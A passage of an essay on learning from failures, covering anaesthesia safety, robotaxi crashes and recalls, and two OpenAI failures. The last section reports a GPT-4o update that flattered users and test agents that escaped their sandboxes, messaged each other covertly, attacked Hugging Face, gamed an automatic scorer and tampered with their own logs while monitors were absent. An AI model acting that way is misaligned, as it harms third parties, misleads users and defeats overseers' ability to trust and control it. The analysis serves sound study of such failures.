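Insurers charged so much because the injuries were severe. Anaesthesia accounted for 3 percent of paid malpractice claims but 11 percent of the money paid, so the average payment was about four times as large as in the rest of medicine. Patients had also usually never met their anaesthetist before, so they had no long relationship that might have made them hesitate to sue.

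On 22 April 1982 the ABC television network broadcast a programme titled "The Deep Sleep, 6,000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage". It described several accidents that looked preventable, and for months afterwards patients arriving for surgery asked whether the anaesthetic was safe.

Ellison Pierce, who became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) in 1984, had been collecting examples of such accidents since the mid-1960s. In the *ASA Newsletter* (2002), he named the insurance crisis and the broadcast as the two main reasons the society adopted monitoring standards in 1986. Most anaesthetists had long opposed such standards. Many resented being told what to do, and many expected a written standard to help the lawyers suing them. That fear was reasonable, because under the Hand rule a victim has to name a precaution the doctor left out, but Pierce says it proved unfounded.

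### Cooper's interviews

When ABC broadcast its programme, anaesthetists already had a good list of what went wrong. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, had compiled it with colleagues, with part of the funding from a federal research grant. They borrowed a technique from aviation, asking people to describe particular mishaps and near misses rather than to imagine possible failures, as Shebl's hospital teams later did.

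In 47 interviews, staff and trainee anaesthetists at one teaching hospital described 359 preventable incidents (Cooper et al., 1978, *Preventable anesthesia mishaps*). Human error accounted for 82 percent and outright equipment failure for 14 percent. The most common incident was a disconnection in the breathing circuit, the tubing that carries gas between the machine and the patient. Accidental changes in gas flow and mistakes with syringes were also frequent.

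During many operations the anaesthetist paralyses the patient's muscles with a drug, so a ventilator has to do the breathing. If the tubing comes apart, the patient gets no oxygen and can suffer brain damage within minutes. Surgical drapes may hide the gap, and the ventilator may keep pumping.

The 82 percent figure for human error is probably inflated, because the researchers left out any incident that might not have been preventable. They also warned that they could compare how often different mishaps came up but could not say how often any of them happened, because one interview might produce a single incident and another fifteen. Some findings did not carry over to other hospitals. In early results from a second hospital, replacing one anaesthetist with another caused as many incidents as it caught, which had not been true at the first. *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures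 in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984) later extended the work to 139 people and more than 1,000 incidents.

Cooper's team thought that equipment design had contributed to many of the errors, as had haste, inexperience and poor communication. In at least a third of the incidents, according to APSF's *From the Literature*, the anaesthetist had been paying attention and had made some other kind of mental mistake. A hospital that looked no further than "human error" would have told its anaesthetists to be more careful, which would not have prevented those incidents.

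### Alarms, standards and old lawsuits

Several Harvard hospitals had serious anaesthetic accidents in the early 1980s, and Harvard's malpractice insurer set up a committee to find out why. Many of the patients had received too little air or oxygen. The committee concluded that better monitoring would have given enough warning to save most of them, and in March 1985 the hospitals adopted minimum standards, which Cooper helped to write. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and pulse at least every five minutes, and use an alarm that sounded if the breathing circuit disconnected. The ASA adopted national standards in October 1986.

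Manufacturers also changed the machines. On modern machines the oxygen and nitrous oxide controls are linked, which makes it hard to give a mixture with too little oxygen. A 1988 American standard defined many such features. According to *Patient Injuries from Anesthesia Gas Delivery*, claims involving gas-delivery equipment fell to 1 percent of anaesthesia claims in the 2000s, and 85 percent of the more recent gas-delivery claims still involved a mistake by the anaesthetist.

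Two newer instruments spread at about the same time. A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to measure the oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether the breathing tube has gone into the windpipe or, by mistake, into the gullet.

The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), which grew out of a 1983 conference in Boston, paid for research and mailed a newsletter to every practitioner. Meanwhile, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, described in APSF's *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986). Practising anaesthetists extracted the medical details from insurers' files on finished lawsuits. Among the first 900 claims, they found 14 healthy patients whose hearts had stopped suddenly under spinal anaesthesia. A single hospital might have seen one such case and dismissed it as a chance event.

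In 1990 Robert Caplan and colleagues reported that breathing problems had caused 34 percent of 1,541 claims, more than any other kind of event. Some patients had been harmed because the breathing tube was in the gullet. In almost half the cases where records showed that someone had listened to the chest to check the tube's position, the sounds had misled the listener. So a careful anaesthetist could do the recommended check and still be wrong. A capnograph would have caught most of these errors.

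The project could not calculate accident rates because insurers' files do not show how many anaesthetics went well. APSF (2001) also notes that claims over-represent severe injuries, though a safety campaign would want to tackle those first. The lawsuits that had put pressure on the profession also produced files that helped it diagnose its failures.

### How far did deaths fall?

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, reported that anaesthetic deaths had fallen from 2 per 10,000 in the 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. That would be at least a fortyfold improvement. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, argued that the two figures cover different kinds of death. He traced the later figure to a study of about a million healthy patients at Harvard's hospitals, which included only the five deaths due solely to anaesthesia.

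Lagasse then examined 184,472 anaesthetics given at two hospital networks between 1992 and 1999. Panels of anaesthetists judged whether a colleague's error had contributed to each death within two days of an operation. The table shows how much the result depends on which deaths are counted.

| Hospitals | Deaths counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 1976–1988 | Healthy patients, anaesthesia solely to blame | 1 in 200,200 |
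| Lagasse's networks, 1992–1999 | All patients, anaesthetist's error contributed | 1 in 13,000 |
| Lagasse's networks, 1992–1999 | All patients, error was a major cause | 1 in 46,000 |
| Lagasse's networks, 1992–1999 | Healthy or mildly ill patients, error was a major cause | 1 in 127,000 |

Changing the definition improves the death rate at Lagasse's hospitals almost tenfold, although the number of patients who died stays the same. His broadest figure is also no better than some estimates from before the reforms. *Anesthetic-related cardiac arrest and its mortality* (2002) gives a similar rate of about 1 in 18,000 at another American teaching hospital, based on only four deaths. But by the 1990s anaesthetists were accepting older and sicker patients, so a steady death rate could hide a real improvement.

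The Harvard hospitals had eleven major accidents in healthy patients between 1976 and mid-1988, and only one came after their standards took effect. But the later period was only about a quarter of the total, so even if the accident rate hadn't changed, there was roughly a one in five chance of seeing one accident or none in that period.

The best evidence of a large fall in anaesthetic deaths probably comes from France, where researchers compared national surveys for 1978–1982 and 1999 and found that deaths had dropped about tenfold.

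Deaths and permanent brain damage made up 56 percent of American anaesthesia malpractice claims in the 1970s, 45 percent in the 1980s and 31 percent in the 1990s. Anaesthesia's share of all malpractice costs fell from 11 to 3.6 percent over fifteen years. Harvard's insurer cut its anaesthesia premium from $17,690 to $11,750 in a single year, and insurers in Massachusetts and Oregon gave discounts to anaesthetists who followed the monitoring standards. The average national premium was about $18,000 in both 1985 and 2002, a fall of about 40 percent after inflation.

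Anaesthesia almost certainly became safer for healthy patients. Whether American deaths fell threefold or twentyfold is much harder to say.

### The oximetry trial

In Massachusetts, expensive claims for lack of oxygen disappeared in 1988, when almost every anaesthetist had begun using oximeters and capnographs. But when Jakob Møller and colleagues tested the oximeter in a large randomised trial in Denmark, they found no clear effect on deaths.

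In a trial published in 1993, 20,802 surgical patients were assigned to have an oximeter or not. Staff with oximeters diagnosed low oxygen 19 times as often and gave more oxygen in response. Signs that the heart was short of blood appeared in 12 of their patients, compared with 26 of the others. But 10 percent of the patients with oximeters had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4 percent of those without, and equal numbers died in hospital. Even so, 80 percent of the anaesthetists felt more secure using the device, and 18 percent said it had helped them avert a serious event.

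The trial is good evidence that oximeters do not prevent a large share of all surgical complications. Most complications come from the operation or the illness, which an oximeter cannot change. The trial also shows that many brief drops in oxygen do little lasting harm, so counting the drops a monitor catches overstates its value.

The trial was far too small to reveal much about deaths caused by anaesthesia. If anaesthesia kills 1 patient in 10,000, even a perfect monitor could have prevented only about one death among the roughly 10,000 patients without oximeters. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, researchers would need about 470,000 patients in each group. The trial also didn't test capnographs, disconnection alarms or the rule about staying in the room. The case for monitoring therefore rests mostly on knowledge of how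 patients were dying. Anaesthetists knew that some died because nobody noticed they lacked oxygen, and the devices make a lack of oxygen much harder to miss.

### Did the lawsuits do it?

Hyman and Silver describe a feedback loop in which serious errors lead to lawsuits, which raise doctors' costs. Doctors put up with this until preventing errors becomes cheaper than paying for them. They then find out what is wrong and fix it, and lawsuits and premiums fall.

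In one reported case, a patient died because a trainee turned off the oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide. The hospital settled the claim and investigated. The machine, a British model, worked differently from the hospital's others and had no alarm. The hospital withdrew it, replaced its older machines and made sure every machine had an alarm for an unsafe mixture.

This loop includes a step where someone identifies how anaesthesia fails, so it doesn't show the strong claim that pressure can make a technology safe without that step. Hyman and Silver are arguing against the common belief that lawsuits make medicine more dangerous by frightening doctors into hiding mistakes, and the history of anaesthesia is good evidence against that belief.

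Pierce's testimony also supports their account of why the profession acted when it did. He was there, and he had no obvious reason to favour plaintiffs' lawyers. But in *Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies*, Pierce called Cooper's work one of a few pivotal events behind the improvement. The two accounts are compatible. The premiums and the broadcast made anaesthetists willing to accept standards, and Cooper's list helped them decide what the standards should require.

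Other causes also contributed. Gaba (2000), in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care*, points out that anaesthesia is dangerous and cures nothing by itself, so it tends to attract cautious doctors. The field also attracted engineers, who looked to aviation and other hazardous industries for ideas.

Evidence from Britain and France makes it harder to credit lawsuits with most of the improvement. Around 1980, British doctors in every specialty paid £195 a year for malpractice cover, yet anaesthesia alone killed about 1 patient in 10,000 in Britain, close to American estimates. Years of much heavier legal pressure had apparently not made American patients safer than British ones. France then had its tenfold fall in anaesthetic deaths, although French doctors faced far fewer suits than American doctors. American lawsuits may still have helped French patients, since monitors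 and standards developed in one country soon reach others.

### Obstetrics and surgery

Obstetricians and surgeons faced similar or higher premiums but did not see similar gains, which suggests that lawsuits were not enough. Obstetricians also adopted a monitor, the electronic fetal monitor, which records a baby's heartbeat during labour. It spread widely from the 1970s, partly because hospitals wanted a record to show in court if a child had cerebral palsy. In trials with more than 37,000 women, continuous monitoring halved the number of newborns who had seizures and raised caesareans by about 60 percent, but it made no clear difference to deaths or cerebral palsy. Most cerebral palsy does not begin during labour, so in most cases the problem the monitor was designed to detect was not the cause.

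Obstetricians have done better when they studied their own failures. A New York hospital that reorganised its maternity care around known errors cut its average yearly malpractice payments from about $28 million in 2003–2006 to under $3 million in 2007–2009, though this is only one hospital and payments can come years after injuries. In Britain, where legal pressure was light, doctors began investigating maternal deaths confidentially in 1952. Maternal deaths from anaesthesia there fell from dozens every three years around 1970 to a handful by the late 1980s.

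American surgeons had no early equivalent of Cooper's study. Their best-known safety programme began in Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, where patients cannot sue surgeons personally. Congress had demanded better figures after criticism of the department's death rates. From 1991 the programme's staff compared hospitals' results, adjusting for how ill their patients were, and looked for the reasons when a hospital did badly. Over about a decade, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 27 percent and complications by 45 percent. Surgery was improving elsewhere too, so the programme may not have caused all of the improvement.

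These examples suggest that studying failures helps whether legal pressure is heavy or light, and that legal pressure alone can lead to the sale of many monitors without preventing the injury people are suing over. They cannot establish much more, because there are only a few specialties to compare and they differ in important ways. An anaesthetic accident usually happens within minutes, in one room, in front of a doctor, and many of the worst accidents result from a lack of oxygen. Surgeons perform thousands of different operations, and an infection may take a week to appear. Anaesthetists may have studied their failures before other specialties did because theirs were the easiest to study.

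Hyman and Silver also cite the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which compared hospitals in New York. It estimated that malpractice claims reduced negligent injuries by 29 percent, but its investigators could not rule out coincidence.

Comparing two kinds of failure within anaesthesia avoids some of these problems, because the doctors and the courts are the same. Cooper's interviews in 1978 identified both disconnected tubes and syringe mistakes. Engineers could build an alarm that detects a disconnection, and claims over gas-delivery equipment became rare. No equally simple device detects that an anaesthetist has picked up the wrong syringe. Urman, Boden and colleagues (2026), in *Medication Safety in Anesthesiology*, found malpractice claims over medication in insurers' files from 2012 to 2022, more than thirty years after Cooper's team listed the problem.

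## Self-driving cars

A robotaxi company writes the driving software, operates the cars and keeps the recordings, so when one of its cars hits somebody, people know whom to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is one reason the market has worked well for self-driving cars. In their 2025 essay, they compared four companies, found that the safer ones had done better in business, and argued that safety was part of the reason.

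| Company | Their description | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet | Careful, open about its results, and the safest | Runs the largest American robotaxi service; investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026 |
| Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM) | More aggressive, with worse results | Lost its California driverless permits in October 2023; GM stopped paying for robotaxis in December 2024 |
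| Uber's self-driving unit | Notoriously lax | One of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018; Uber sold the unit in December 2020 |
| Tesla | Aggressive, accused of using customers as testers | Began a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 |

Tesla doesn't fit the pattern well. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was too early to say how much its attitude to safety would hurt the company. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a 2019 death involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, but investors still valued the company at more than $1 trillion at the end of the year.

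The other three are also weak evidence about cause. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had enough money behind it to afford to be careful. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, had no accident like Uber's or Cruise's, and it closed in 2022 because its owners no longer wanted to pay for it. The founder of Starsky Robotics, a driverless truck company that failed in 2020, complained that investors cared about new features but had little interest in safety engineering. Adding companies like Argo and Starsky to the table would make the correlation look weaker. The aftermath of the two worst accidents is more informative because it shows who acted and why.

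### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the last seconds before the crash in detail.

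The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. At 44 mph, the car could have stopped in about 140 feet, even within the limits Uber had set on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their own lanes. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, although she was walking steadily across the road, the software did not predict until the last moments that she was likely to enter the car's path.

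With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software detected her directly in the car's path. Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Nothing alerted the operator during that second. By the end of it, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and its designers had not let it brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. She had been about 73 feet away when the delay began. At the braking force that police measured for that car and road, stopping from 43 mph takes about 68 feet, so full braking at that moment might just have saved her.

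The Volvo's own emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with this system working. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but the margin is large.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars, and it seldom checked the recordings of operators. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

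People at Uber knew that jaywalkers were a hazard. Instructors used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. The software engineers still didn't design the system to account for jaywalkers, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary-engineering claim. Test driving hadn't exposed the problem either, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In most of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the test car.

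After the death, Uber found and fixed these faults quickly. It stopped testing the next day, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. By December 2018, its software kept an object's history when the label changed, accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked without the one-second delay. Uber and Volvo had regarded their systems as incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies, so Uber changed its radar's frequency.

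### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her in front of a Cruise car with nobody in it. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

The Cruise car's software wrongly classified the collision as a blow to the side of the car and did not detect the person underneath, so it pulled out of traffic, which is a sensible response to most small collisions. Almost any human driver who felt that impact would have got out to look. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and told NHTSA that the same fault might cause a serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

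The next day, Cruise employees met officials and played them a video of the accident. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said its officials saw the video only as far as the first stop, and learned of the dragging from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had meant to show the whole video instead of describing the accident themselves. Bad internet connections interrupted the video at some of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine.

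The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. Cruise had resumed testing with safety drivers by the time GM gave up on robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

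### Customers, regulators and investors

Customers had almost no part in either outcome. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months before the Tempe accident. Cruise did have passengers, but California suspended its permits within 22 days of its accident, so it is unknown whether they would have switched to Waymo. Neither victim was a customer of the company whose car hit her, so both injuries were externalities. Riders have less reason to punish a company for harming other people than for putting riders in danger.

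Regulators had the most direct effect, but they had been slow to act. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, even though the city's fire department had complained about dozens of driverless cars getting in its way. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state had Cruise halve its fleet. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation small but helpful, yet also say that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence. If so, much of what looks like a market response to Cruise was the result of state regulation.

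Investors reacted less predictably. In April 2019, thirteen months after the death in Tempe, Toyota and two other investors put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber sold the unit during the pandemic, when the company was losing money and needed to cut costs. GM's managers said they left the robotaxi business because it would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. Cruise's accident had made both problems worse, since Waymo kept expanding while Cruise did not.

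The causal claim is fairly convincing for Cruise, provided that "market forces" includes a regulator who can close the business. It is less convincing for Uber, and Tesla's case is evidence against it. Customers and investors also need to know which company is safer. Waymo publishes its crash data, while Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes in 2025.

### How many miles it takes

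Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Human drivers in America were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in n miles is

e^(−rn)

If r is the true death rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a death, an observer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Setting 3/n equal to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives n = 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

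This is the easiest case because it assumes no deaths. If there is one death, the observer needs about 435 million miles to reach the same conclusion, and if there are two, about 580 million. If a car really is 20 percent safer than a human driver, showing this takes roughly 11 billion miles.

Waymo is now approaching or passing the first of these totals. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that its cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million each week. At that pace they would have reached roughly 240 million by November 2026, and the company has been adding cars. But its cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and that September a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and was then run over by another driver. Waymo's software may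 not have caused either crash, but a fair comparison has to count both because the human figure of 1.09 includes deaths of every kind.

The fault in Cruise's software shows why waiting for a crash record is a poor way to find rare failures. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without anyone at the wheel. If the fault occurred once every 10 million miles, the company had about a 40 percent chance of seeing it in that distance. If it occurred once every 100 million miles, the chance was about 5 percent. Cruise could easily have expanded to many more cities before the fault appeared.

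### What Waymo's record shows

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates sooner. A peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driverless travel with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The company's claim of "twelve times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), is the same reduction. Waymo's cars also had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, though the data fit any reduction between 39 and 99 percent.

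Most of the researchers work for Waymo, and they had to estimate how many human crashes never reach the police. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re avoided that problem by using insurance data. It found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, when human drivers would have produced about 26. Only very large errors could explain differences of this size. Waymo's service almost certainly injures fewer people than human drivers would on the city streets where it operates.

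Waymo's record provides much less evidence about deaths, or about freeway rides, which Waymo opened to the public only in late 2025. It also combines miles from many versions of the software. Each new version can introduce a fault that 100 million miles driven by earlier versions may not reveal.

Comparisons with human drivers also depend on the choice of driver. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said in a statement, quoted by Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that in its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the human would have hit her with at least five times the energy. But in the model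 the human driver starts at the same speed as the Waymo. A careful driver might already have slowed down, because according to NHTSA it was drop-off time, and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby. The agency is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to drive near schools at such times.

### Looking for failures before release

Waymo does a lot of hazard analysis. Its safety reports describe fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis, which nuclear engineers and hospitals also use. Its staff staged thousands of awkward situations on a former air base in California, including people jumping out of portable toilets at the roadside. It also tests new software in simulations of past and invented encounters before releasing it.

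John Scanlon and other Waymo researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then simulated Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. When the software replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 percent of the crashes and made another 10 percent less severe. In most of the rest, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

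Simulating fatal crashes lets Waymo learn from accidents that other people have already had, as the IIHS does when it designs a crash test. The simulations don't test for mistakes that human drivers seldom make, such as driving off with somebody under the car, and they won't catch a car that breaks the law without hitting anyone.

### The school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus extends its stop arm and flashes its red lights. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and down its far side while children were getting off. Somebody filmed it, and a news report of the video prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October.

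By then Waymo was already investigating, because its own monitoring had shown its cars passing buses more often. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Its cars have instructions to keep out of the way of buses, and a software release dated 20 August had changed how they predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus, and move off to make room. The instructions were older than the release, but they caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions. As with the Cruise car, a feature meant to be helpful made a stopped car move when it should have stayed still.

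Waymo spotted a fault that had hurt nobody, diagnosed it within weeks, decided on a repair on 30 October and had installed it in every affected car by 17 November. No carmaker that relied on owners bringing their cars to a garage could have fixed a whole fleet in less than three weeks. The trial-and-error claim is most attractive in cases like this.

Cameras on the Austin school district's buses had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, and the district's lawyer wrote that five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which offered reassurance about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five may not show that the repair failed, since some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that on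 20 November the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon.

Federal officials took up the request when Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at those times, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company refused to suspend service around schools, saying that its cars now did better near buses than human drivers. Waymo had already made the repair by the time it filed the recall, so the recall changed nothing in the cars, but it gave the public a written diagnosis and a date from which to judge the result.

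The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin district had counted 23, Blad reports. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo had met with the district the previous December to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns. That meeting suggests Waymo's engineers did not think the problem was fully solved.

Waymo had correctly identified one failure mode, but a different one led to the same dangerous result in at least one later incident. On 12 January a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*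 (2026) notes that five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo waited. The November repair dealt with cars that wrongly tried to make way for a bus, and could not have prevented a wrong answer from a person.

Other faults have also come to light through use. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, and again because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to NHTSA. In both cases the company restricted where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent repair. The Austin district had asked for this kind of precaution. It works before anyone has fully diagnosed the fault, though someone still has to know roughly where the danger is.

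In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the school bus repair had worked. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency said that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the repair date and that it wants to identify their causes.

That may be less bad than it sounds, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and much more time has passed since. Suppose there were 25 incidents in those two months and 35 in the next seven months of school. Most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 60 percent. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, although schools were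 closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket. To judge the repair, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met before and after it, and how many they passed.

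## General-purpose AI systems

A robotaxi has one job, so its engineers can define most of its failures in advance. A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, may draft a will for one user and repair a payroll program for the next, so nobody can list everything it might do wrong. Some of these models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers by themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published detailed accounts of two failures. One was in a product that hundreds of millions of people were using, and the other mainly involved a model that the company never meant to release.

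### A model that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

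The flaw came from the model's training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

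Some invented scores show how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users give the frank answer 3 and the flattering one 9. If user approval makes up 10 percent of the total, the frank answer wins, 7.5 to 5.4. If a change raises that share to 20 percent, the frank answer still wins, 7.0 to 5.8. But if three such changes together raise it to 40 percent, the flattering answer wins, 6.6 to 6.0. In the real update, too, each change had looked beneficial on its own.

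OpenAI did not require new versions of its models to pass a test for flattery before release, although its employees had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The new version did well in the other tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

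Users soon complained that the model had become obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, four days after the update began. It then started adding a test for flattery to its release process and promised that behavioural problems could block a release.

The trial-and-error claim does well here. Many people saw the failure at once, OpenAI could reverse it in about a day, and its engineers had a diagnosis within about a week. (Neither of OpenAI's accounts measures how often the model flattered people before and after, so outsiders can't tell how far the problem fell.)

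The strong claim does less well, because customers pushed the model both towards flattery and away from it. Their approval helped teach the model to flatter, and the users in the trial liked the result. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that approval buttons and such trials will push a model towards flattery "up to an absurd level". Klein and Leffler's customers leave a firm once they discover that its product is bad, but someone who enjoys hearing that his business plan is brilliant may not discover that the advice was bad until the business fails.

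### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a collection of 898 problems called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, on virtual computers without internet access. Instead, they found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet and attacked other companies' systems.

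OpenAI asked two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR (a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities), to examine the records. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, 700 of which joined the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: they cheated to get higher scores, kept working on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

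Engineers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. It is a small and literal case of Russell's incomplete objective, because the score counted solved problems but did not account for whose computers the agents broke into. Training had probably made the cheating worse. During one of the main model's training runs, the model tried more often to find hidden files and probe the system's limits, and the training then reinforced these attempts.

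METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers, as was commonly reported. By then the agents could already produce an answer to any of the problems, and most of their effort went into getting the scorer to accept that they had found it properly. They also tampered with the logs of their own actions. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but it agrees that many agents carried on for days after they had an answer. It adds that its scorer never checked how the agents found their answers, so the attack gained them nothing. The agents' motive affects the remedy, because storing the answers more securely would not stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

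OpenAI already had software for monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which might have prevented the break-in. These monitors covered much of the company's training and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI worked out afterwards that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company had also tested the models with weaker safeguards to see what they were capable of. It found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could make the agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

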